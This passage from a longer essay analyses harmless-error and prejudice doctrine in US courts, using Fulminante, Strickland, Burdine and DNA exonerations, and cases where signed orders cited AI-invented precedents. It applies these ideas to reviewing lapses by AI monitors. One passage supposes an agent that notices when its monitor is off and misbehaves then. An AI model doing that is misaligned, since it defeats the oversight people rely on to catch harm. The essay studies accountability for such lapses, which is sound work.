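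If the lawyer had objected and then appealed, Weaver would generally have been entitled to a new trial without showing that the closure made any difference. Instead, he raised the closure five years after his conviction, as a complaint about his lawyer's incompetence. The U.S. Supreme Court required him to show either a reasonable probability of a different result or, assuming for the sake of argument that this would also be enough, that the closure had made his trial fundamentally unfair, and he could show neither. The Court cited the same concerns about late retrials and finality as in *Brecht*, and added that the trial judge had never had a chance to reopen the doors.

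Those reasons concern cost and fairness to the trial judge, and they don't make the effect of an empty public gallery any easier to estimate. Because Weaver raised the error five years later instead of on a prompt appeal, the difficulty of estimating that effect counted against him rather than the state.

### Taking out one confession

In *Fulminante*, the five justices who found the error harmful examined how the pieces of evidence depended on each other. The prosecutor had admitted to the jury that the circumstantial evidence was "a little short" of proving that Fulminante fired the gun, so without the first confession the case would have rested on the second, which had some odd features.

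Donna Sarivola testified that Fulminante told her about a brutal murder when she casually asked why he wasn't going home to his family. She said she was disgusted, but she did not tell the authorities, and she later went on another trip with him. Anthony Sarivola was in the car and heard the conversation but did not mention it to investigators for more than a year. Both Sarivolas entered the federal witness protection programme, so the jurors could have suspected she had something to gain.

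Jurors who had already heard the first confession had a reason to overlook all this. Donna's story also made Anthony Sarivola's more believable, although he was a poor witness who had admitted fabricating a tape recording in an earlier FBI investigation. Justice White observed that each confession, though easy to attack alone, was hard to dismiss when heard with the other.

The first confession also led to the admission of other damaging evidence. To explain why Fulminante wanted Sarivola's protection, the prosecution showed that Fulminante knew about Sarivola's links to organised crime. This made Fulminante look like someone who sought out criminals. Without the confession, Sarivola would have had no reason to testify, and the jury would not have heard about those links.

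Suppose jurors would think Donna's account of the second confession 40% likely to be true if they heard it alone, and 90% likely after hearing Anthony's account of the first. A judge who excludes the first confession but still treats Donna's account as 90% likely to be true will wrongly conclude that little has changed. The Arizona court seems to have made a similar mistake when it wrote that, without the first confession, the jury would have had "the same basic evidence". Rehnquist agreed with that court and called the case "a classic case of harmless error".

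Barry Edwards, a political scientist (not the judge Harry Edwards), says judges can disagree about whether an error was harmless in two ways. They may agree on how much difference the error made but disagree about how much is tolerable, or they may tolerate the same amount but imagine different trials without the error. The dispute over Fulminante's confession seems to have been mostly of the second kind. Rehnquist imagined the same trial with one fewer witness, while White imagined one in which the remaining witness's testimony had lost its main support.

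### Testing jurors and judges

An experiment can avoid some of this guesswork, because the researcher can run the trial both with and without the error. After *Fulminante*, *Coerced Confessions and the Jury* (Kassin and Sukel, 1997) reported two studies of whether a coerced confession can be harmless. Eighty-five psychology students acted as mock jurors and read a transcript of a murder trial. In some versions, the defendant had confessed under high or low pressure, and the judge had ruled the confession admissible or inadmissible. A control version had no confession.

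The confession made convictions more common even when the students recognised it as coerced, when the judge had excluded it, and when they said it had not influenced their verdict. The last result means that asking people whether an error influenced them may not reveal what it changed.

With 85 students and five versions, each version had at most 17 readers on average, so any comparison between two versions is imprecise. The students also worked from a transcript, while jurors watch the witnesses and deliberate. Deliberation might correct some of the effect or amplify it.

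An appeals court has to decide whether an error changed one particular jury's verdict, and even a larger experiment would only give an average. It might show that a confession raises the conviction rate from 20% to 50%, but nobody could tell which verdicts the confession had changed, just as nobody could tell which harms were avoidable in the example of the missed faulty changes.

Judges have training and experience that students lack. Wallace and Kassin (2012) gave 132 judges from three states a summary of a murder case. The judges recognised that a high-pressure confession was coerced, but it still made them more likely to convict when there was little other evidence. They were able to set the confession aside when answering questions about harmless error.

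This is evidence for the rule, since it suggests that judges can discount a confession when that is their explicit task. But a case summary is much simpler than a trial record. The judges in *Fulminante* remembered to exclude the first confession but disagreed about how much less credible the second one was without it, which is harder to test with a short summary.

### Two hundred people cleared by DNA

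Another check is to examine convictions that courts upheld and DNA tests later proved wrong. In *Judging Innocence* (2008), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett traced the appeals of 200 people with such convictions. According to Wetmore's summary, courts ruled an error harmless for 32% of those whose appeals led to written decisions. For 16%, a court accepted that a claim was valid but still denied relief because it considered the error harmless. The University of Virginia also quotes Garrett as saying that his figure of a third applies to "those with written decisions", not all 200.

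Wetmore adds that the 16% made up about a third of the sixty cases in which a court found merit in a claim. If 16% is about 20 people, roughly 125 of the 200 had written decisions, and about 40 of those 125 received a harmless-error ruling. He also gives a lower figure of 26%, apparently out of all 200. That would be 52 people, more than the 40 above, so the 26% probably refers to a different group.

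Ron Williamson spent eleven years on death row in Oklahoma for a murder committed in 1982. The evidence included hair comparisons, testimony from informants and his account of a dream, which prosecutors presented as a confession. In 1991 the state's criminal appeals court found the errors at his trial harmless, partly because of that supposed confession. DNA tests later cleared him and identified the murderer as Glenn Gore, a key prosecution witness.

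The courts already had DNA results in Leonard McSherry's case. A test excluded him before his sentencing in 1988, and a more advanced test excluded him again in 1991. A California appeals court still called the evidence of his guilt "overwhelming", because the victim had identified him and described a house that matched his. He left prison in 2001, after a further test matched another man.

Wetmore concludes from cases like these that errors courts had called harmless contributed to wrongful convictions, but a defendant's innocence doesn't always show that the error contributed. James Tillman, a Black man, spent sixteen years in prison after a white woman wrongly identified him as her attacker. Connecticut's highest court held that even if the judge had instructed the jury badly about her identification, a correct instruction would not have changed the outcome. DNA proved that Tillman was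 innocent, but it did not prove the court wrong about the instruction. A perfectly instructed jury might also have believed a sincere victim and convicted him, in which case the error was harmless under the counterfactual test.

The DNA results show that no one in Garrett's sample was guilty, so any judge who upheld one of these convictions because the remaining evidence proved guilt was factually wrong. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against the guilt-based test than against the effect-on-the-verdict test.

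The sample contains only innocent people, so every finding of guilt in it is a mistake, and it cannot show how often the rule goes wrong. The 32% is the share of these innocent people who received a harmless-error ruling. To calculate the share of such rulings that were wrong, one would also need to know how many of them courts issued in comparable cases where the defendant was guilty. If courts issued 4,000 rulings in all, 40 mistakes would be 1% of them, and if they issued 40,000, it would be 0.1%.

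The number of known mistakes is also too low, by an unknown amount. DNA can clear someone only if the criminal left biological material and the authorities kept it. Rape cases therefore dominate the sample, while most robberies leave nothing to test. But the sample probably makes appeals look worse than they are in one respect, because it omits innocent people who went free after winning an appeal and so never needed a DNA test.

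Garrett's comparison with other prisoners is more informative. Courts reversed the convictions of 14% of the exonerees before DNA cleared them, a rate indistinguishable from that for comparable rape and murder convictions. If appeals were good at detecting innocence, the exonerees should have won more often than a group in which most people were presumably guilty. A sample of this size could miss a difference of a few percentage points, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges can reliably recognise an innocent defendant from a transcript.

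### How an error spreads through the evidence

Wetmore thinks judges go wrong partly because they treat the remaining evidence as unaffected by the error. A confession can influence an eyewitness who is later asked to identify someone. An early identification can lead the police to concentrate on one suspect, and by the time of trial, that identification may be impossible to separate from the evidence they found afterwards.

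In Christopher Tapp's case in Idaho, for example, the police gave him details of a murder over several long interrogations, and he kept changing his story until it included himself. A state appeals court ruled in 2001 that the police had violated his right to a lawyer when they took his statements on four of the days. It found the error harmless, partly because he had repeated his admissions in later interviews. But a suspect who has learned the details of a crime from the police can repeat them in later interviews too. In 2019 genetic genealogy led investigators to another man, who confessed.

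The legal test for eyewitness identifications has a similar flaw. In Garrett's study, 29 exonerees argued on appeal that the police had steered a witness towards them, and none won on that claim. Courts can admit such an identification if it seems reliable anyway, and they count the witness's certainty as one sign of reliability. Social scientists object that steering can make a witness more certain, so courts may excuse the error because of certainty that the error produced.

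Wetmore proposes that appeals courts sometimes send a case back to the trial court for a hearing on what the error changed. He would use these hearings when the remaining evidence looks solid but includes kinds common in wrongful convictions, such as confessions and identifications. Defence lawyers could challenge the reliability of that evidence. This would address a real weakness of appeals, because judges could learn how the investigation developed instead of relying on the trial transcript alone.

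He also discusses a form on which jurors would record, right after the verdict, how important each disputed piece of evidence was. The form would at least preserve what they thought at the time. But the students in Kassin and Sukel's research denied that the confession had influenced them when it evidently had, and real jurors may do the same. Jurors who had heard both of Fulminante's confessions could hardly have known how they would have reacted if they had heard only the confession to Donna.

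The strongest objection to these reforms, which Wetmore raises himself, is that judges may find fewer errors if it becomes harder to call them harmless, much as Harry Edwards had seen judges narrow a rule to save a conviction. The objection seems weaker against hearings than against a stricter test, because a hearing is much less of a burden than a second trial, so a judge who can order one has less reason to avoid finding an error.

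### Judging a missed warning from the record

A reviewer of an AI oversight lapse usually has a harder task than an appeals judge. The judge has to imagine the trial without something that was part of it, such as a confession, and can read that confession in the record. When the lapse was a failure to warn, the reviewer has to imagine a warning that was never given, with no evidence of how clearly it would have described the fault or how the staff would have responded.

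The rest of the record may also be misleading. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves a faulty code change, an engineer then approves it too, and a tester runs only the routine tests. The record seems to show three separate checks missing the fault, which suggests that a warning from the monitor would have made little difference. But the engineer may have skimmed the change because the monitor had passed it, and the tester may have skipped the harder tests for the same reason. Their approvals are like Donna Sarivola's testimony, because part of their apparent weight comes from the error under review. The reviewer needs to find out what each person knew about the monitor's decision, and when.

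Unlike a trial, a software review can be partly rerun. A company could show the same change to a group of engineers and attach the missing warning for a random half of them. With automated reviewers, it could repeat this hundreds of times at little cost. The company could then estimate how often the warning would have worked, though people who know they are being tested may be more careful than they were during the original review. The estimate is enough for a risk standard, but it does not show what one engineer would have done in the original case.

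If a re-run is impossible, the outcome will often depend on who has to prove what, as it did for Weaver. It is better to decide this before an incident, because afterwards everyone knows how much damage there was, and people tend to judge a decision by its result (*outcome bias*). The company usually controls the logs, so if it loses whenever the effect of a lapse is unclear, it has a reason to keep good records.

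## Burdine v. Johnson: the lawyer who slept through the trial

A defence lawyer is one of the main checks on a prosecution, and convicted people often complain that theirs did the job badly. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court set the ordinary rule for these complaints. The defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below a reasonable professional standard, and courts strongly presume that it met that standard. The defendant must also show prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that the result would have been different with competent representation.

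This puts the burden on the defendant, whereas under *Chapman* the state must prove an error harmless. The Court reasoned that the state cannot prevent a defence lawyer's mistakes, and that any given mistake is as likely to be harmless as harmful.

The Court defined a reasonable probability as one "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". It gave no number, but said the defendant need not show that the mistakes *more likely than not* changed the result. Courts use that tougher test when new evidence turns up after an otherwise fair trial. A defendant with an incompetent lawyer has not had such a trial, so there is less reason to trust the result, and the Court required less proof.

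Suppose a competent lawyer would have had a 30% chance of winning an acquittal. The defendant would lose under a more-likely-than-not test but could win under *Strickland*. If the chance were only 3%, he would almost certainly lose under *Strickland* too. *Strickland*'s test has a lower threshold but is still all or nothing, so in the earlier example of the missed faulty changes, a judge using it would probably blame the monitor for all 10 harms even if staff acted on only 40% of warnings.

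### Marshall's dissent

Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), was the only justice to reject the prejudice requirement. He argued that judges often cannot tell from a transcript how a competent lawyer would have done, because the incompetent lawyer helped produce the transcript. If a lawyer never looks for an alibi witness, the record contains no alibi. The prosecution's case may look overwhelming only because nobody attacked it properly.

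Marshall also thought the majority had misunderstood the purpose of the right to a lawyer. In his view, the right protects the innocent from conviction and also ensures that everyone who is convicted, including the guilty, is convicted through fair procedures. He would therefore have ordered a new trial whenever a lawyer's work fell below the required standard, whatever the effect on the verdict.

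The argument about missing evidence is a good reason not to make defendants prove too much, but it doesn't justify a new trial after every serious mistake. Some mistakes leave enough of a record to show that they did no harm, as when a lawyer misses a filing deadline and the judge accepts the document anyway. If one accepts the argument about fair procedures, it justifies Marshall's rule, because the argument rests on a process standard. But judges might respond to the rule, as with other strict reversal rules, by calling fewer lawyers' performances substandard.

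### Asleep in a capital trial

In January 1984, a few months before *Strickland*, a Houston jury convicted Calvin Burdine of capital murder, and he received a death sentence. He and Douglas McCreight had robbed W.T. Wise, who had once lived with Burdine, and Wise died of stab wounds. The police said Burdine had confessed to stabbing Wise after McCreight did. At trial, Burdine admitted the robbery but denied the stabbing, and said detectives had forced him to confess. The court had appointed Joe Cannon to defend him.

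Eleven years later, a Texas judge held a hearing about whether Cannon had slept. Judge Benavides's opinion in *Burdine v. Johnson* (2001) and the dissents describe what the witnesses remembered. The jury foreman remembered two to five episodes of half a minute or less. Another juror remembered seeing Cannon nod or doze five to ten times, once for at least ten minutes. A third said he fell asleep repeatedly, especially in the afternoons. The court clerk, Rose Berry, said he slept for long periods while the prosecutor questioned witnesses. The Texas judge found her the most convincing, partly because she sat close to Cannon and did not have to pay attention to the testimony.

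The trial judge, the prosecutor and another juror had noticed nothing. Cannon said he sometimes closed his eyes and tilted his head forward to concentrate.

The trial took 12 hours and 51 minutes in front of the jury. By the foreman's account, Cannon slept for at most two and a half minutes, or about 0.3% of that time. The clerk's account implies that he slept far longer, but nobody could say how long. The Texas judge found only that Cannon had dozed and fallen asleep "during portions" of the trial, in particular while the prosecutor was presenting evidence.

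He recommended a new trial. Texas's highest criminal court accepted his findings about the sleeping but refused to order one, because Burdine had not met his burden under *Strickland*. A federal judge in the Southern District of Texas disagreed and granted relief in *Burdine v. Johnson* (1999). The next year, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that ruling by two votes to one. In August 2001 the full court reversed the panel by nine votes to five. The state could retry Burdine, but it could not rely on the 1984 conviction.

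### When courts presume prejudice

The full court relied on *United States v. Cronic*, which the U.S. Supreme Court had decided the same day as *Strickland*. In *Cronic*, a young lawyer with a property practice had 25 days to prepare for a complex fraud trial. The Court held that these facts did not justify presuming prejudice. But it described some situations in which harm is so likely that a case-by-case inquiry into the effect is not warranted. These include having no lawyer at a "critical stage" of the case, and having one who entirely fails to test the prosecution's evidence. The defendant then gets a new trial, as with a structural error.

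The court in *Burdine* had to decide whether to treat a sleeping lawyer as ineffective, under *Strickland*, or as absent, under *Cronic*. Texas argued that Cannon was in the room and that his dozing was poor performance. Courts had required defendants whose lawyers were drunk, on drugs or mentally ill to prove prejudice, and the state saw no clear difference between those cases and this one.

Benavides replied that a drunk lawyer still exercises judgment, however badly, while an unconscious one exercises none. Judge Barksdale, who had written the panel's decision and now dissented, objected that impaired judgment may well be worse than none. He is probably right about some cases, since a drunk lawyer might ask a disastrous question that a sleeping one would not.

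The distinction is still useful because it depends on what a later court can examine. A drunk lawyer's questions and objections are in the transcript, so a judge can consider whether a sober lawyer would have done better. When a lawyer stays silent, courts usually assume that the silence may have been a tactical choice, but they can't assume that about a lawyer who was asleep.

### Nobody knew when he slept

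Barksdale explained in *Burdine v. Johnson* (2000) that the panel required proof of prejudice because no one could identify which parts of the trial Cannon had missed. He might have slept through important testimony, or just as easily while the prosecutor introduced 46 photographs of recovered property, to which the defence had no objection.

The panel searched the transcript for long stretches in which Cannon said nothing and found few, but this is weak evidence that he was awake. Two witnesses at the Texas hearing remembered the judge or prosecutor waking him by speaking to him, so a reply in the transcript does not show that he had heard what came before it. Silence is also poor evidence of sleep. Barksdale pointed out that the prosecutor, whom nobody accused of sleeping, said almost nothing for 36 pages of Burdine's testimony.

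So both sides agreed that the record could not settle the matter. Benavides took this as a reason to presume harm. The Texas judge had found that Cannon slept while the state presented evidence, and Burdine was the only defendant, so all that evidence was against him. If Burdine also had to identify the testimony Cannon missed and show that it mattered, he would have to prove prejudice before the court would presume it.

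Benavides compared the case with an earlier one in which a lawyer fell ill and missed two days of a conspiracy trial. On those days the prosecution could present evidence only about the other defendants, and the Fifth Circuit still presumed prejudice. It would be odd to treat Burdine worse when the evidence presented while his lawyer slept concerned him directly.

Barksdale's dissent drew the opposite conclusion. *Strickland* had justified presuming prejudice partly because such failures are easy to identify and, where the prosecution causes them, easy to prevent. Neither was true here, since the trial judge and prosecutor said they had noticed nothing. A presumption is also meant to spare courts a long search through the record. If a court has to search the record anyway to find out whether the lawyer was absent for long enough, it might as well look for actual harm.

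Barksdale also blamed Burdine for the lack of evidence. Burdine had praised Cannon after the trial, asked for him to handle the appeal, and raised the sleeping only after nearly 11 years, when memories had faded. Burdine's new lawyer then admitted that Burdine had nudged Cannon awake during the trial, although Burdine had never testified about it. Barksdale would have inferred from this silence that Burdine's testimony would have shown Cannon sleeping during unimportant parts of the trial. He also feared that defendants would watch their lawyers sleep, say nothing, and complain only if they lost.

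The delay is a fair criticism, but the inference goes too far. Burdine may have had other reasons not to testify, such as the risk of giving prosecutors something to use at a retrial. Keeping quiet as a tactic would also be a strange gamble for someone facing execution. Cannon handled the first appeal himself, so the complaint's absence there is not surprising.

Judge Higginbotham, who voted with the majority, disputed that a trial can be divided into important and unimportant parts. A lawyer who misses testimony is less able to cross-examine the witness and later to discuss the testimony when arguing to the jury. In a capital trial, the lawyer is also trying throughout to persuade the jurors not to vote for death. Higginbotham thought a sleeping lawyer could be worse than an absent one, because jurors who see the judge and prosecutor carry on may conclude that the trial is a formality.

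This is a strong reply to the claim that the timing was decisive, but weaker evidence that Cannon's sleeping changed the verdict. Burdine had admitted taking part in the robbery, and the jury had heard his confession, so an alert lawyer would probably have had little chance of winning an acquittal. It is more plausible that a better defence would have persuaded the jury to spare him the death sentence. The presumption therefore makes most sense as a judgment about the procedure. The majority could not trust a capital trial in which the defendant was repeatedly without a working lawyer, even if the verdict was probably correct.

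The ruling did not settle how much a lawyer must sleep before prejudice is presumed. The majority referred to repeated unconsciousness through "not insubstantial" portions of the trial, and limited its decision to the facts of the case. Barksdale objected that the Texas judge had never found how long, how often or how deeply Cannon slept. He conceded that prejudice might well be presumed if the judge had found repeated unconsciousness during a substantial part of the trial. *Burdine v. Johnson – To Sleep, Perchance to Get a New Trial* (2001), an article in the *Loyola Law Review*, criticises the majority for mixing two tests from other courts. One depends on whether the lawyer slept through a substantial part of the trial, and the other on whether the defendant's interests were at stake while the lawyer slept.

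### One lawyer asleep, another awake

The Fifth Circuit returned to the problem in December 2025 in *Alvarez v. Guerrero*, where the defendant had two lawyers. Two jurors swore that Juan Carlos Alvarez's lead lawyer had repeatedly fallen asleep during his capital trial in Texas. In a two-to-one decision written by Judge Jones, the court refused to presume prejudice because the other lawyer had participated actively throughout.

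The legal test was also stricter than in *Burdine*. Under the 1996 Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which did not apply to Burdine's older petition, Alvarez had to show that the Texas courts had unreasonably applied clearly established Supreme Court law. No Supreme Court decision dealt with a defendant who had two lawyers, only one of whom was asleep.

Judge Richman's dissent focused on what the second lawyer could do. Under the practice at the trial, only the lawyer responsible for a witness could cross-examine or object. The lead lawyer was responsible for 16 of the 27 prosecution witnesses in the guilt phase, so if he slept while one of them testified, his colleague could not take over. The majority replied that the colleague might have suggested questions, and that nobody had identified a question the lead lawyer should have asked. Richman thought it virtually impossible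 to reconstruct what an effective cross-examination would have revealed, a point Marshall had made in 1984.

Companies often have several monitors too. A second monitor makes up for the failure of the first only if it sees the same actions and has the authority to stop them.

### A monitor that was off

Suppose an AI monitor reads an agent's transcript and wrongly rates a dangerous action as safe. A reviewer can compare the rating with the same transcript and judge whether a competent monitor would have flagged the action. This lapse is a mistake, and something like *Strickland*'s test can be applied to it.

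Suppose that someone switched the monitor off for part of a 13-hour run, and nobody logged when. The monitor gave no rating during the outage, so there is none to assess. If the company kept the agent's transcript, it can run the monitor over all of it afterwards, which no court could do for Burdine's trial. If the company didn't keep the transcript, whoever has the burden of proof will lose, whether that is a customer who has to prove that the outage let something harmful through or a company that has to prove that it did not.

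A risk standard needs less information, because nobody has to know which actions the monitor missed. If the agent took 200 actions that the monitor should have read, and the monitor was off for 5% of the run, it missed about 10 of them. If 1% of such actions are harmful and the monitor normally stops 80% of those, the outage allowed about 0.08 harmful actions on average (10 × 0.01 × 0.8). But this estimate assumes that the outage was unrelated to what the agent was doing. It would be far too low if the agent could tell when the monitor was off and waited until then to misbehave.

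## Court orders that cite cases invented by AI

In many American trial courts, a judge announces a decision and asks one side's lawyer to write the order. The judge may edit the draft or sign it as is. Lawyers now often use AI for this kind of writing, and language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and page numbers. Invented cases are easy to catch, because anyone who looks one up will find that it doesn't exist. One ends up in a signed order only if the lawyer who drafted the order, the opposing lawyer and the judge all miss it.

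An appeals court that finds an AI-invented case cited in a trial court's order must decide what to do with the order, and sometimes also what to do about the people who should have checked it. *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a Georgia decision of June 2025 as the first its author had seen in which a court noted that a judge had cited such a case.

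Judge Watkins's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) concerns a woman who wanted to reopen her divorce. Her husband had notified her only by publication, and she argued that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order, apparently written by the husband's lawyer, that cited two nonexistent cases. The appeals court vacated the order and required a new hearing. It also fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed, for an appeal brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were bogus.

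The appeals court had no transcript of the first hearing. Without one, Georgia courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law, but Watkins held that the invented cases rebutted the presumption and made meaningful review impossible. The court therefore did not consider whether the refusal had been right.

### A murder case in Georgia

In May 2019 Hannah Payne saw Kenneth Herring leave the scene of a minor traffic accident, followed him and shot him dead, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026). She received a life sentence for murder and then asked for a new trial, partly because her lawyer had not asked the judge to instruct the jurors on citizen's arrest or defence of others. To succeed on this ground, she had to show prejudice under *Strickland*.

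The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request in briefs drafted partly with AI. After a hearing, the judge told her to prepare the order denying the request. She emailed a 37-page draft to the judge's office and the defence, and the judge edited and signed it two weeks later. At least eleven of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

Leslie explained some of them in an affidavit attached to Mosley and Leslie (2026), *Supplemental Brief of Appellee by the District Attorney*. Two of the invented cases had different names but the same year, volume and page number. Both appeared on the same page of the order, so a careful reader might have become suspicious without looking anything up. They were supposed to show that Georgia courts rarely find prejudice when a lawyer fails to request a citizen's arrest instruction that the evidence does not support,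 which concerned the question the judge had to decide.

In the same brief, the state withdrew nine authorities from its appeal papers and argued that this did not affect "the correctness of the trial court's ruling". Leslie added that, to the best of her understanding, real precedents and the trial record also supported the state's position. She may be right. The state was making much the same argument about Payne's lawyer, saying that the missing instructions could not have changed the verdict because the evidence of guilt was overwhelming.

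In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the trial court's order because it contained "numerous fictitious or misattributed case citations". Justice Land, writing for the majority, did not respond to the argument about the citations or consider whether the judge would have made the same ruling without them. He told the trial court to issue a new order with no false citations, and barred both sides from drafting it. The justices disagreed about one of the penalties, but none objected to vacating the order.

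This is a process standard, but its effects are mild. Payne's conviction still stands, and the trial judge may deny her request again based on real cases. The remedy also takes much less work than the new trials that the defendants in *Chapman* and *Fulminante* won, because the judge has already held the hearing and only has to write a new order. The Supreme Court of Georgia could easily have spent longer working out what influence the false citations had than the judge will spend writing that order. The main drawback is probably that Payne has to wait longer for a decision on her appeal.

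The new order will roughly repeat the decision without the false citations, but a second denial would be weak evidence that they had no influence the first time. A judge who has already denied a request may deny it again to be consistent, or because the arguments in the old draft still seem persuasive.

The court separately suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal education. At oral argument, the justices had asked her whether the citations were in her draft, and she had said that she did not believe so and that the order had been revised. The court also admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented from the admonishment because the district attorney had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies.

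The trial judge who signed the order received no penalty. The Supreme Court of Georgia only encouraged trial courts to review draft orders carefully, and left any disciplinary proceedings to the bodies responsible for lawyers and judges. By October 2026, according to WSB-TV, another Georgia court had responded to the case by requiring anyone who uses AI in a filing to disclose it and certify that the citations are accurate. That rule does not cover the judges who sign the documents either.

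### A dispute over a dog

A California court order based on invented cases survived an appeal. Joan Pablo Torres Campos had asked a San Diego court for shared custody of a dog, Kyra, two years after he and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the March 2026 appeal decision, in which Justice Buchanan traced how a case called *Marriage of Twigg* moved from one document to the next.

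*Twigg* came from a Reddit article by a blogger who writes about divorce and pets. Munoz cited it in a declaration to the court, and Torres's lawyer replied without noticing that it was fictional. A court commissioner, acting as the judge, ruled for Munoz and told Torres's lawyer to write the order. The commissioner signed the lawyer's draft, in which the only legal authority for giving weight to the "well-being and stability" of the two people was *Twigg* and a second invented case, apparently generated by AI.

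Torres appealed, and Bonar cited both cases to the appeals court. When Torres's side finally pointed out that they were fictional, Bonar called the accusation baseless, gave more false details about *Twigg*, and argued that the commissioner had relied on it. She later explained that she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the court's official record. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026), an article about the case, describes fake cases gaining legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. Each new appearance of *Twigg* seemed to confirm that the case was real, although nobody had ever looked it up.

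Buchanan held that a judge abuses their discretion by relying "in material part" on fictional cases. He accepted that the factors in the order might have been legally proper and that the commissioner could have reached the same result using real law. The order was still defective because of how she reached that result, since the invented cases might have affected how much weight she gave each factor. This is closer to the effect-on-the-verdict test than to a counterfactual one.

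Torres still lost, because his own lawyer had written the order and never objected to the citations. The court held that he had forfeited the complaint by not raising it in time. Buchanan was confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error. He had discretion to overlook the forfeiture but refused, because that would have excused the lawyer's failure to check her own draft. The order therefore stands even though no court has found the error harmless.

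Bonar argued that she deserved no penalty because she had not meant to deceive anyone and the error had caused no prejudice. The court fined her $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. It had imposed a $1,500 fine in an earlier case of fabricated citations, but Bonar had kept insisting that *Twigg* was real and had never fully explained where the extra details came from.

Torres's lawyer was not fined, although she had a duty to verify every citation in her draft. Her client lost his best argument because of her lapse. The commissioner faced no consequences. A week after the decision, the judges added a footnote saying that California's standard on judges' use of AI seemed to apply only when judges or their staff use AI themselves. They wrote that it was "equally important" to check the citations in drafts that lawyers submit.

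### A judge who had been warned

In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a different district of the California Court of Appeal reviewed a ruling by a trial judge who had no such excuse. A mother in Fresno had asked for a restraining order to protect her young son from his father, who she said had hit the boy. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited a nonexistent case and misdescribed the statute. The mother's lawyer promptly pointed out both mistakes. The judge then denied the restraining order in a ruling that reproduced the faulty passage almost word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol.

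California law lists four kinds of abuse, any of which is enough, but the ruling treated one of them, causing a reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, as a requirement in every case. Intentionally causing bodily injury is a separate kind, and it best fitted the mother's allegations. The mistake about the statute could have decided the case by itself, so we can't tell from *H.C.* what the judges would have done about an invented case cited alongside a correct statement of the law.

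Their analysis of prejudice is one sentence long. They wrote that their "confidence in the outcome is sufficiently undermined to justify reversal" and cited an earlier case for the view that this meets the prejudice requirement in California's constitution. The wording is close to *Strickland*'s. They did not estimate the chance of a different ruling or separate the effect of the invented case from that of the misread statute.

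The trial judge had also ignored the mother's request for a formal statement of the reasons for the decision. The appeal judges noted that this failure can be harmless but may require reversal when they need the statement to review the decision, as they did here. Because there was no statement and the ruling was copied from a brief, they had almost nothing that showed how the trial judge had weighed the evidence.

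The court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different judge. It quoted the rules that require lawyers to be honest with a court but imposed no penalty on the father's lawyer. It did not mention AI or consider how the cited case got into the brief. The decision is unpublished, so lawyers in California generally cannot cite it as precedent.

The mother won her appeal after objecting, but Torres had not objected and lost his. This gives lawyers a good reason to check the other side's citations, which they are often better placed to do than a busy judge.

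### Two false citations found before the hearing

The English High Court considered a milder case in July 2026. Romania wanted to extradite Andreea-Maria Tobosaru, who had sold fireworks without a licence, and a man with several minor convictions. Both appealed. Extradition required a sentence of at least four months. Each had received a combined sentence that met this threshold, but the separate sentences at issue were all shorter. *Pilecki*, a real House of Lords decision, held that the threshold applies to the combined sentence.

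The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), acting for Romania, told the court that later cases had continued to follow *Pilecki*. Two of the cases it cited did not exist. Its junior barrister cited them again in a second document. The judge who gave the pair permission to appeal did not notice the false citations. The judge's failure to notice cannot have harmed the pair, because the citations supported Romania and the judge still gave the pair permission to appeal.

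About a week before the hearing in February 2026, the appellants' lawyers searched for the two cases and couldn't find them. The CPS's junior barrister had independently found the problem shortly before. The final written argument for Romania left out the two cases but contained no statement to the court that they were false.

The judge dismissed both appeals in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* and wrote in a postscript that the errors had "no impact on argument or the court's judgment" (Sweeting, 2026). Under an outcome standard, he could have left the errors unmentioned. He described them at length because a similar error could have done serious damage in a different case. This reasoning is based on risk and treats the episode as a near miss.

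The risk may not have been small. Two people found the error independently, which is reassuring, but apparently only as the hearing approached, eight months after the CPS filed the document. If the first judge had refused permission, the appeals might have ended before anyone looked. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* quotes the barrister Matthew Lee, who warned that later readers may assume someone has checked a citation because it has appeared more than once.

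The court penalized nobody. Sweeting accepted the CPS's apology and its assurance that it had not meant to mislead, and Legal Futures found no sign that he had applied a 2025 English ruling about when to take further action. The CPS concluded that AI had probably produced the citations but that the main failure was human, because the lawyer who reviewed the document had not checked it properly. Managers reviewed 78 of that lawyer's other cases and found no similar problems. If those cases were a random sample, it is unlikely that more than about 4% of the lawyer's work was affected, but the review provides little evidence about the work of the lawyer's colleagues.

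### Penalties that do not depend on the result

These decisions show that a court can punish a lapse without undoing the result, or undo the result without punishing anyone. *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California employment case, is another example of punishment that left the result in place. The appeals court upheld the judgment and, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion*, fined the losing side's lawyer for citing invented cases. It also refused to make that side pay the winner's legal fees, partly because the winner's lawyer had not noticed the fake cases until the court raised them.

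| | The court penalised a lawyer | The court penalised nobody |
|---|---|---|
| The court undid the decision | *Shahid*, *Payne* | *H.C.* |
| The court let the decision stand | *Torres Campos*, *Noland* | *Tobosaru* |

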